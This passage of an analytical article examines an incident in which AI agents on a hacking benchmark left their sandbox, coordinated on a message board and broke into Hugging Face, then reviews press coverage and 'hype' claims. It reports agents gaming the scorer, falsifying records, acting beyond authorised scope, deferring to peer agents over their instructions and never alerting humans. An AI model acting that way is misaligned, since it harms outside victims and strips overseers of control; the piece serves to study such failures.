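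The investigators' interpretation of that record is less certain. Three people could not read so much text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI provided the usage for free, and the investigators estimate it was worth about $400,000. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and in one case did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have.

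OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the internal research model themselves. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

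### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but this does not show which model was more prone to such behaviour, because the split also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI had launched.

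Most agents on the board had tasks they could not complete as set. Each task specifies the flaw an agent must use to retrieve a hidden flag, but sometimes that flaw does not give the agent enough access to reach the flag. The benchmark's makers did not intend this and estimate that it affects 30 to 40% of the tasks.

Within an hour of the first message on the board, an agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking the program. Another agent, whose task was solvable, obtained its flag properly and confirmed that it matched the one this method produced. Wijk and colleagues report that this took less than four hours.

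The agents thought they needed more than the flag. Some had read the ExploitGym paper online and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. But OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted what they had and received full marks. OpenAI acknowledges that everything they did afterwards brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

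The agents believed they still had to get past this second check, so they tried to find out how it worked. On 9 July, one of them noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another model's attempts at CyberGym, the related hacking test. The agent asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The agents hoped such records would give them clues about the scorer. Some also thought part of the scoring system might run on Hugging Face's computers.

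Wijk and his co-authors had their analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason given in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
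| Computers or credentials that agents could share | 66 |
| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis agents judged that the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. These categories overlap, since an agent might want another agent's record to see how the scoring had worked. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the results carefully, so the exact figures may be wrong. But the order of events supports the same conclusion, because agents that already had the flags had less reason to steal answers.

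The July explanation was still partly right. Many agents were interested in solutions, and they copied private test material. In August, OpenAI still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, though it said in the same post that most of the agents already had the correct flag. Both statements can be true if agents first left the test to search for solutions and then continued because they were worried about scoring.

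### How separate agents came to work together

The agent that started the main message board was running out of budget, the amount of work that OpenAI allowed each agent. It passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. While active, this successor sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The successor was not the main organiser of the attack on Hugging Face, though, and seemed to abandon the effort when other agents found no connection between Hugging Face's computers and the test.

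The agents developed rules for sharing what they had built or broken into. An agent could claim ownership of something, veto a plan or ask the others to hold off. This often worked, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. OpenAI also describes agents getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only other agents. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the METR investigators, considers whether these were real sacrifices. Many of the volunteers had little budget left. Others had already seen a flag they were not supposed to have, and thought the scorer would fail them whatever they did. One reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that had proposed one line of experiments withdrew from it because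 the risk to its score seemed too high.

Many of the sacrifices were therefore smaller than they appear. But one agent agreed to end its run early after others pressed it to, even though it had a very large budget left. Agents also regularly shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and some wrote that they wanted to help their "peers".

### What the agents knew about the limits

Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the test's own server. Another reached the same conclusion but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the test, though they looked for this in only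 10 to 30 transcripts.

These doubts rarely stopped an agent. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, although some may have joined only briefly. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, a second vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it.

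None of the agents tried to warn a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some reasoned that reporting the problem was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the authority.

OpenAI gives an example of how this could override an agent's doubts. An agent planning to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system paused after recognising that its instructions did not cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although neither agent had the authority to approve the attack.

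Agents also tried to mislead the scoring and falsify parts of their records, but the investigators found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

### How training may have encouraged it

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. All the evidence that these patterns came from training is from OpenAI, because the outside investigators had agreed not to examine that question.

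OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a practice social-media site and make the post's "updated" time show a particular date. The site had no setting for this. The agent explored the computer it was working on, took full control of it and changed the time from there. The agent received a positive reward.

Suppose a model attempts this task ten times. In nine attempts it stays within the site's limits and fails, and in the tenth it takes over the computer and succeeds. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the tenth attempt, including earlier steps it can also use in other tasks, such as looking for a way around a missing tool. After many rewards of this kind, the model may try to get past a restriction whenever a task seems blocked.

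OpenAI searched the records of a training run that contributed to the internal research model and found that this sort of probing became more common as the run went on. It says that rewarding the behaviour "may have contributed" to what happened in July. The trend supports this explanation but does not show how much of the later behaviour the rewards explain. OpenAI also points out that users sometimes want a model to find an unexpected shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what training should reward.

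The company had also trained the internal model to keep working on difficult problems, and its agents rarely gave up on ExploitGym. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI had allowed them more reasoning, perhaps partly because they had more time to come across it.

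An impossible task alone was not enough to make an agent join. If OpenAI spread its agents evenly across the benchmark, thousands of them had tasks they could not solve, and most of those agents never used the board. OpenAI says it is now expanding its use of training that rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and asking for help or stopping.

OpenAI traces the message board to teamwork training, which teaches its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate. This often began with a note an agent had left itself in a shared system. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

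After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would break into outside systems while attempting ExploitGym. In early experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This suggests that the tendency also depended heavily on the test conditions, and it makes the choice to run the July tests without those instructions look more important.

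OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been rare, but several of the contributing factors had been present since May, and Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

### Did the models "go rogue"?

Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, said a swarm of OpenAI agents "went rogue and hacked another company". That is accurate if "rogue" means acting outside the operator's control and against its wishes, since OpenAI did not want the attack and learned of it only afterwards. Some critics object that the word shifts blame from the company to its software, but who is to blame is a separate question from what the agents were trying to do.

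None of the investigations reports that the agents rejected their task or wanted to be free, which "rogue" can also suggest. OpenAI had assigned them a hacking test, and they used forbidden means to try to pass it. They collected credentials and took over computers mainly because they thought these would help with the test. Some also ended their own runs early, or accepted a serious risk of doing so, which would be odd for agents trying to survive or escape. The early part of the attack on OpenAI's own network had a similar purpose. According to OpenAI, an agent that tampered with the software-package service was trying to make its assigned program easier to attack.

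The agents' goals did shift during the incident, however. Some stopped thinking about what would help with their own tasks and looked for access or information that might be useful to the group. One described itself as having "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. The group was still trying to beat ExploitGym, but some agents were now seeking access without a clear idea of how it would help. Wijk and colleagues noticed this even in an agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators. It hoped that records on Hugging Face might contain something new, and it had plenty of budget left to look.

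## How did news reports connect the two events?

When Altman's interview came out on 25 July, reporters knew far less about the incident than OpenAI and its outside investigators would reveal a month later. They had OpenAI's statement that its models had broken into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test, Hugging Face's announcement, and few dates. They still connected the break-in with Altman's remark within two days. Some only mentioned that one had followed the other. Others presented the incident as a reason to believe Altman or as an embarrassment to him, and some readers thought both were marketing.

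### Six reports compared

ABC News, Fortune and the Russian site Life.ru covered the remark on Monday 27 July, Life.ru in an article titled *ИИ выходит из-под контроля?* ("Is AI slipping out of control?", 2026). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity*, from the computing site Tom's Hardware, was harsher than the ABC News and Fortune reports. The Taiwanese technology site TechNews followed on Tuesday with *Hugging Face 遭駭事件後奧特曼再稱已進入「奇點」，但遭反駁只是忘了幫 AI 設圍欄* (2026). SAYS, an English-language Malaysian site, explained the term "singularity" to its readers and mentioned the hack in passing.

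| Outlet | Claim in the headline | Interval stated | Link made |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, US | Altman claims the singularity has arrived | "Days after" | Sequence only |
| Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez), US | Altman thinks the singularity is here, but an expert denies that the breach proves it | "Last week" | Possible support, then doubt |
| Tom's Hardware | Altman says AI has entered the singularity, after OpenAI's models cheated on a benchmark | "Two weeks after" | Embarrassment |
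| TechNews, Taiwan | Altman again claims the singularity after the hack, and a critic replies that he forgot to fence the AI in | "After" | Possible support and embarrassment |
| Life.ru, Russia | Is AI slipping out of control? ChatGPT's developer announces the "era of singularity" | None in the headline or summary | None stated, though the question hints at one |
| SAYS, Malaysia | Altman says the singularity is here, and what that means | "After" | Sequence only |

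ABC News mentioned the hack directly under its headline, then opened the article by describing the singularity as progress that "may prove difficult to fully control". Someone who reads those two lines together will probably take the hack as an illustration of the singularity, though ABC did not present it as one or claim that it supported Altman or counted against him. The article also covers Anthropic's decision in April to hold back a model with dangerous hacking ability, a presidential order on testing new models, and job cuts, but ABC put none of these directly under the headline.

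In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez linked the two events himself. After quoting Altman, he wrote, "It's easy to see why he might have a point," and immediately described the escape. He then gave more space to Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, who disagreed. Fortune's headline included only the disagreement, which gives the impression that someone had offered the breach as proof. Altman had not done so in any published account of the interview.

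In his Tom's Hardware article, Luke James set Altman's grand claim about the singularity beside the rather shabby behavior of OpenAI's models. According to the headline, the models cheated on a benchmark, and according to the line below it, they burned computing power "to steal answers". James was relying on OpenAI's explanation of 21 July, the best one available until the August reports revised it.

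TechNews seems to have combined two American articles. Its URL repeats Fortune's English headline almost word for word, and its article quotes the same expert. The line about a missing fence matches a Forbes headline ending "He Just Forgot The Fence", which appears in a list of coverage in *Sam Altman says we are in the singularity* (2026), from the news aggregator Byoviral.

TechNews' summary also attributes to Altman the view that AI is crossing a threshold beyond human understanding and control. Altman did not define the singularity in that passage, and his remarks about it were cheerful. He said only that the moment he used to joke about had come. The difference matters because a report of escaped models would have been obvious evidence for him if he had said that AI was passing out of human control.

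Life.ru published about nine hours before ABC News and credited the American site Business Insider. Life.ru's headline did not mention the hack but still raised the fear of losing control, which many people already associate with the word "singularity".

None of the six outlets argued that both events were marketing. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that "some labeled the incident a marketing stunt" but did not name them. The idea did appear in readers' comments under the Tom's Hardware article. One reader wrote of "a marketing singularity". Another wondered whether the hack was a marketing claim too, and added that Altman needed to keep investors interested before a stock-market listing.

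### Days or weeks?

The reports give different intervals mainly because they count from different events. The later, fuller chronology gives these gaps before the podcast's release on 25 July:

| Event | Date | Days before the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach an outside site | 8 July (UTC) | 17 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 14 |
| Last agent action that Hugging Face recovered | 13 July | 12 |
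| Hugging Face announces the attack | 16 July | 9 |
| OpenAI discloses its role | 21 July | 4 |

Altman's remark therefore came "days after" OpenAI's disclosure and "two weeks after" the break-in began. Riemer and Peter correctly wrote that OpenAI had disclosed the escape "days earlier".

ABC News was less consistent. In the body of the article, it wrote that the remarks came days after OpenAI "revealed" the attack, which is correct if the remarks are dated by the podcast's release. In the line under the headline, it wrote that Altman "spoke days after OpenAI's technology hacked another company". This counts from the hack rather than the disclosure, and the hack had ended 12 days before the release. The wording also implies that Altman spoke on or near the day the podcast came out.

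Quiroz-Gutierrez made a similar slip when he wrote on 27 July that the agent had broken out of its sandbox "last week". OpenAI had announced the escape the previous week, but it had happened almost three weeks before he wrote.

The companies were partly responsible for the confusion. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had disclosed the exact date of the attack. The best clue came from Hugging Face, which announced on Thursday 16 July that the incident had happened "earlier this week". That phrase implied Monday 13 July at the earliest, but the break-in had begun on Saturday 11 July. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, met journalists on 23 July but avoided their questions about the incident, saying that the company was still investigating.

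Tom's Hardware had the break-in's start date, 11 July, but drew a doubtful conclusion from it. James wrote that OpenAI "took ten days to tell Hugging Face who was responsible". Ten days passed between the start of the break-in and the public disclosure, but OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face privately on 20 July, the day it made the connection. The delay was mostly because OpenAI had not noticed what its own agents had done, which is a serious failing but different from keeping quiet about it.

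The choice of interval also affects how the remark sounds. "Days after the hack" suggests that Altman was celebrating while the attack was fresh. Counting four days from the disclosure relates the remark to the publicity instead. By then the public knew about the break-in, so an optimistic interview was bound to look awkward, whenever he had given it.

### When did Altman record the interview?

Nobody appears to have published the episode's recording date. Morse's page for the show lists the episode's release date and length and has a one-line description of Altman. ABC News and Fortune say when the podcast came out, but not when it was recorded.

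What Altman could have known when he spoke with Morse depends heavily on the missing date of their conversation. Before 16 July, Hugging Face had not announced an attack. Between the 16th and the 19th, he could have read about an attack by an unidentified AI agent, but OpenAI had not yet linked it to its own tests. From 20 July, he could have known that OpenAI's models were responsible, and as chief executive he probably would have learned it quickly.

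Some weak signs suggest that Altman recorded the *Relentless* episode early. Its published summaries do not mention the incident, while he discussed it at length on *Invest Like the Best*, which came out only three days later. His good mood on *Relentless* would also be a little surprising so soon after an incident that, by his own account, affected him strongly. But Morse was asking about how to start a company and may have had no reason to raise the subject. Altman also remained an optimist after the incident, so his mood is not strong evidence. The podcast's schedule does not show when he recorded the episode either, since Morse's previous one came out on 1 July, more than three weeks earlier.

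Publication dates can easily mislead, as an interview with Elon Musk from the same week shows. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competing AI business within SpaceX, told The Economist that leading AI companies should review one another's models before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that he recorded the interview on Monday 20 July, the day before OpenAI's disclosure. Because it came out on Thursday 23 July, readers could naturally mistake his proposal for a response to the break-in. Even Quiroz-Gutierrez's article first describes Musk's comments as coming "after" OpenAI's announcement and gives the recording date only further down.

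No comparable detail is available for *Relentless*. We therefore cannot tell from the order of publication whether Altman was commenting on the incident, dismissing it, or aware of it when he spoke, which weakens the reading of the remark as tone-deaf. The only firm fact is that the episode came out after the disclosure, and Morse may have set the release date long before.

### Musk's post

Musk tied the incident to the claim that the singularity has begun more clearly than any other prominent person, including Altman. On Wednesday 22 July, the day after the disclosure, he posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. He was replying to another user's summary of several recent advances in AI, which included the attack on Hugging Face.

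The connection is still loose, because Musk wrote one short sentence in response to a whole list and did not single out the attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote only that Musk's post "may have been a reference" to the singularity in roughly Vinge's sense.

Musk had taken much the same position more than five months before the break-in, in response to a very different event. At the end of January, people were sharing bizarre conversations from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 February that Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, wrote "We're in the singularity", and Musk answered "Yeah". Musk also called what was happening "the very early stages of the singularity". In May, according to Tom's Hardware, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, also told an audience that they were standing in the foothills of the singularity.

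Musk's July post came three days before the podcast, so he cannot have been answering Altman. Later coverage often obscured this order. In his article of 27 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted Altman, described the incident and then wrote that Musk had "joined the debate on X", which makes the post sound like a reply to Altman. His own article of 23 July had dated the post to Wednesday. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* wrongly put Musk's declaration a few weeks before Altman's.

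Some of the confusion may come from Musk's habit of repeating himself. On 6 August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quoted a longer version of his remark: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Axios dated this version to the week before, which would place it after the podcast. The article set the two men's statements beside the departure of Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to found a company that aims to automate AI research. It took this upheaval as evidence that the people building AI see something extraordinary coming.

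Musk and Altman are also opponents, in court and online, over OpenAI's move towards becoming a for-profit company, so Musk had no obvious wish to help Altman promote OpenAI. But he sells AI himself, so their agreement is not between disinterested observers.

### How the pairing spread online

*Welcome to July 22, 2026* (2026), an issue of the AI newsletter The Innermost Loop, jokingly linked the incident to the singularity on 22 July, three days before Altman's interview appeared. It opened with the line "The Singularity just filed its first incident report". The wording was partly house style, since the newsletter regularly begins with the words "The Singularity".

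The remark seems to have circulated at first without mention of the hack. The oldest of the nine headlines on Byoviral's list, from Yahoo Tech on 26 July, has only Altman's claim and the words "This is the moment". A day later Quartz ran "Sam Altman says we're in the singularity after AI hack". Of the other headlines, only Forbes' line about the fence alludes to the escape. The list's Yahoo entry for 27 July has the same headline as the ABC News article, but not the line underneath that mentioned the hack. Someone who only skimmed headlines could have missed the connection, or seen it only in Quartz's headline, where "after" is ambiguous.

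Quartz's use of "after" leaves open whether the hack prompted Altman's claim or only preceded it. In a headline, the word often suggests a cause, but it can also mean just that one event followed another.

The National CIO Review's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says AI Has Reached the Singularity* went further by combining reactions to separate events into one dispute. The trade site for technology managers credited Quartz and Yahoo Tech, and placed the remark "just days after" the incident. Its passage on people who disagreed with Altman cited Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who had dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation, and then the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had called the incident "a wake-up call". Bengio's comment was about the break-in, and someone could share his alarm while agreeing with Altman about the singularity.

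*OpenAI's Sam Altman Declares Humanity Has Entered the 'Singularity' Era*, from the anonymous summary site 0dev, went further and described Altman as "pointing to" the hack when he made his remark. Nothing in the published accounts of the interview supports this. It isn't clear which article the site was summarising, but the error is easy to make from a report that puts the remark and the incident in neighbouring paragraphs.

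The same thing happened to Musk. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* says he pointed to recent cases of AI systems hacking outside computers and solving open mathematical problems. He had only replied to another user's list. He may well have agreed with every item, but the article attributed the case for the singularity, including the hack as evidence, to someone far more famous than the user who wrote the list.

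Live Science also linked talk of the singularity to Anthropic's disclosure, on 30 July, that its model Claude had got out of a closed test environment and hacked several outside organisations. It presented this and the Hugging Face break-in as unexpected events behind that talk, but quoted experts who blamed poor security instead. The wording of such reports probably strengthened the association between the hacks and the singularity. Riemer and Peter argued, in a version of their article from the University of Sydney (2026), that the habit of seeing human qualities in these systems makes the hack "sound like an awakening".

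## Was it hype?

People who dismissed the events of July as "hype" meant at least four things. Some thought OpenAI had invented or staged the incident. Others accepted that the break-in happened but thought OpenAI had announced it like an advertisement. Some objected to the "rogue AI" story because they thought it shifted blame from the company to its software. And some took Altman's singularity remark as a pitch to investors before OpenAI's planned share sale. The case against staging is very strong, but it does little to address the other three criticisms.

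Nobody seems to have measured how many people held any of these views. Martin Alderson wrote in *The first known runaway AI agent*, a blog post from the days after the disclosure, that "the majority of people" seemed to think the incident was a marketing stunt, judging by the commentary he had read. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, reported a similar mood for the news site Futurism on 27 July. The journalist Casey Newton saw it in replies to one of his posts on the social network Bluesky. These are impressions, and people who reply to posts are not representative of the public. One of the few available figures is the more than 1,300 likes that a LinkedIn post by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru had received by 23 July, but Gebru was attacking OpenAI's marketing and did not suggest that the hack was fake.

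### Did anyone stage it?

OpenAI's past gave people some reason for suspicion. Wilkins saw a familiar pattern of a large company using scare tactics to manipulate opinion. He cited John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who had recalled in the Guardian that in February 2019 OpenAI called its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. By Wilkins' account, the resulting excitement helped the company secure $1 billion from Microsoft. Thickstun summed up the method as "loudly proclaim how dangerous AI is, and investors will hear how powerful it is".

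A more recent story had also made people wary. In June, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, and some people took this to mean that Mythos had hacked the National Security Agency. The cyber analyst Shoshanna Cox pointed out that such systems have no connection to outside networks, so getting in would require physical access. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, a news report on the reactions to OpenAI's disclosure, compares the Mythos story with OpenAI's.

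A company's habit of exaggerating is a good reason to check its story, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular event happened. With GPT-2, OpenAI made predictions about its own unreleased model that outsiders could not test. In July 2026, the victim had its own logs, so OpenAI's account was not the only record of the event.

Alderson's main reply was that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's disclosure. Hugging Face did not name OpenAI and wrote that it did not know which model the attacker was using. If the two companies had planned the affair together, Hugging Face would have had to fake its ignorance as well as the attack. It also advised its users to replace their access keys and apologized for any disruption. It would be strange for a hosting company to harm its own reputation this way to promote another company's product.

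An X user called jd_pressman argued that people who call the incident a stunt are implicitly accusing Hugging Face of deceiving the police. The alternative, he wrote, is that OpenAI thought it good for business to give Hugging Face grounds for a criminal complaint. Weiß (2026) quotes this post and agrees with it in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt"). The FBI declined to comment when The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities. The evidence that anyone went to the police therefore comes mainly from Hugging Face, with some support from Reuters' sources.

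Weiß also quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles thought some people would believe anything if it sounded cynical enough. In his view, no company would try to sell a product by admitting that it sometimes escapes control and "commits multiple felonies". Alderson likewise doubted that a publicist could think of a worse headline than "dangerous AI escapes lab". These arguments are weaker evidence than the logs because they rely on what a sensible company would do, and companies sometimes misjudge their publicity badly.

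Alderson considered whether a stunt might have been meant to make open (freely downloadable) models look unsafe. *A big week for AI denialism*, an issue of Newton's newsletter Platformer, notes that OpenAI had reportedly lobbied in Washington for restrictions on Chinese open models. OpenAI did sign a letter defending open models, led by the chip company Nvidia, after the letter was published. But the incident became an argument for open models, because Hugging Face reported that it had needed one to investigate the attack. On 27 July Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, partly out of frustration that Hugging Face could not use the leading American models.

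Newton called the stunt theory "ridiculous". OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had hacked one of its partners, and the company had not noticed for days. He compared people who tell others to "follow the money" with climate deniers who think scientists are motivated by funding. Newton tells his readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but his argument does not rely much on OpenAI's own claims. The post that drew the angry replies was about agents leaving notes on how to get past OpenAI's controls. Reuters had learned of the notes from unnamed people, and OpenAI had not announced them. One Bluesky user still called the story "basically a marketing pitch", arguing that anonymous sources were confirming how powerful the secret model was.

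The investigations published in August make it very unlikely that the incident was staged. Someone faking it would have had to write the whole message board and the agents' private reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues studied, and make both match what Hugging Face had found on its own servers. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, so the outside investigators could not be sure that nothing had been left out. But Hugging Face's logs did not come from OpenAI, and Modal separately confirmed that an agent had broken into a customer's application.

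James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, expressed this doubt more carefully in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), which discussed OpenAI's account together with Anthropic's disclosure of its own escapes. He found both companies' explanations plausible and praised them for publishing when they could easily have kept quiet. But he thought outsiders could not fully verify the accounts or know whether they were complete. OpenAI's August report showed that its first account had omitted facts, mostly warning signs and staff decisions that made the company look worse. None of the omitted facts suggested that someone had arranged the attack.

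The incident also disrupted OpenAI's own research, which is hard to explain as publicity. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model and accepted tighter controls on its computers "at the cost of research velocity", as it said on 21 July. It later slowed some of its most advanced work. These measures alone do not rule out a stunt that got out of hand, but together with the records from Hugging Face they make one very unlikely.

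### Did OpenAI turn the disclosure into an advertisement?

Newton's phrase "AI denialism" fits people who think nothing happened, but not the best-known critics of OpenAI's announcement, several of whom took the break-in more seriously than OpenAI did in the announcement.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher and hacker, told Straight Arrow that the statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". On LinkedIn he wrote that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, not his marketing team. He thought the real story was that OpenAI was "completely reckless" in weakening its models' safeguards, running the models in poor sandboxes and failing to watch them closely enough to stop them. The August reports supported much of this, since OpenAI had run the July tests without the monitors it already used on many training runs.

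Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She objected most to the word "partnership", according to Combs's article in The National, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* She said Hugging Face had caught someone using bots to exploit its security flaws, then learned it was OpenAI. She had expected that someone might go to prison.

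Her account is slightly wrong, because OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face, but her complaint about the word is fair. OpenAI titled its post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", and Altman thanked Hugging Face on X "for the partnership on this". The companies did work together from 20 July, but before that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which the title does not reveal.

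Other parts of the post also read like promotion:

- OpenAI wrote that the incident involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and would help people judge what models can now do.
- It included a chart from a British government institute that compared leading models' hacking ability, and it named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models that were getting better at long attacks.
- It invited security teams to apply for its trusted access programme and try the models themselves.
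- It ended with a grateful quotation from Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive.

The post contains no apology. Hugging Face, which had done far less wrong, had apologised to its own users five days earlier.

OpenAI also described its test environment as "highly isolated". That description makes the escape sound more impressive and the company more careful, but later evidence does not support it, because agents had already reached the internet from OpenAI's sandboxes in May. Alderson was unimpressed by the escape even without knowing this. He pointed out that services of this kind are meant to limit the software that engineers can install, but many will fetch material from almost any website unless someone locks them down. He saw the escape more as a familiar case of people trusting a tool too much than as a breakthrough in AI. He still thought the attack as a whole was credible and that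 worse attacks would follow.

OpenAI's omissions also tended to favour it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the company had not disclosed what data the agents reached or how long they had access before anyone noticed. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report on the attack, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report and promised to publish its own within weeks, but its disclosure was still poor for the company whose models had carried out the attack.

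Hugging Face had something to gain too. "The PR spin is a little too clean. Both companies look great," wrote Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer of the software company Box. In her view, OpenAI could show off a frightening ability while looking responsible, and Hugging Face could promote open, collaborative safety. Delangue's quotation in the OpenAI post fits this reading, since it says the incident "proves a point we've long believed" about openness. But within days, on 25 July, when Altman's interview came out, he asked OpenAI for the details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A partner happy with a joint publicity campaign would have had little reason to make those demands in public.

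Gebru thought OpenAI had played down the matter, and Ceylan thought it had exaggerated how powerful its technology was. Both can be right. Exaggerating a model's power can even help a company play down its own mistakes, because the more capable the model seems, the less people ask about the security that failed to contain it.

The Italian news site Startmag describes a similar suspicion in articles by the journalist Luca De Biase and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who directs a centre for digital ethics at Yale. The suspicion is that OpenAI deliberately loosened the safeguards for an experiment, then turned its failure into a compelling story about what its models could do. OpenAI had disclosed that the safeguards were loosened and given a reasonable purpose for it, but it did not disclose in July that staff had seen earlier escapes.

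Newton took this kind of argument more seriously than the stunt theory. He granted that OpenAI might benefit from framing a security failure as proof of its models' ability, but doubted that any benefit would outweigh the risk of a model it could not control. That is a good reason not to cause such an incident, but a weaker reply to Hutchins and Ceylan, who were talking about what OpenAI did afterward. The incident had already harmed the company by then, and describing it in flattering terms added very little harm.

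Describing the attack as unprecedented did carry some risk for OpenAI, because it strengthened the case for stopping work on its models. OpenAI's safety framework provides for halting development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until suitable safeguards exist, and Platformer reported that outside experts thought the attack had met that standard. OpenAI did not answer when Newton asked whether the threshold applied. The story also made a poor advertisement for a coming product after the correction of 28 July, which stated that the most capable model involved would never go on sale.

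The post of 21 July was therefore partly promotional, and the critics were right about its tone. It is much less clear that OpenAI wrote it mainly to advertise. No internal drafts or messages showing this have come out, and a company trying to limit the damage from a serious failure might have published nearly the same text, since it would also have stressed cooperation, quoted a forgiving victim and left out the embarrassing parts. OpenAI also admitted some things it would have left out of an advertisement, such as the need for better monitoring of its internal tests.

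### Did the "rogue AI" story shift the blame?

Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, told Straight Arrow that AI companies borrow the appeal of science fiction by presenting a model as "almost" a living being that does things on its own. He took OpenAI's message to be "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model", rather than an admission that it had botched an experiment. He called this very good storytelling and thought it succeeded because journalists on deadline repeat the press release.

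Journalists supplied the word "rogue", which OpenAI did not use in its post of 21 July. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport collected some of the early coverage, including a line in The Hill that OpenAI had "revealed that some of its AI agents went rogue". The Associated Press brought up James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*. Klingebiel's criticism of the press is therefore better supported than the suggestion that OpenAI chose the word.

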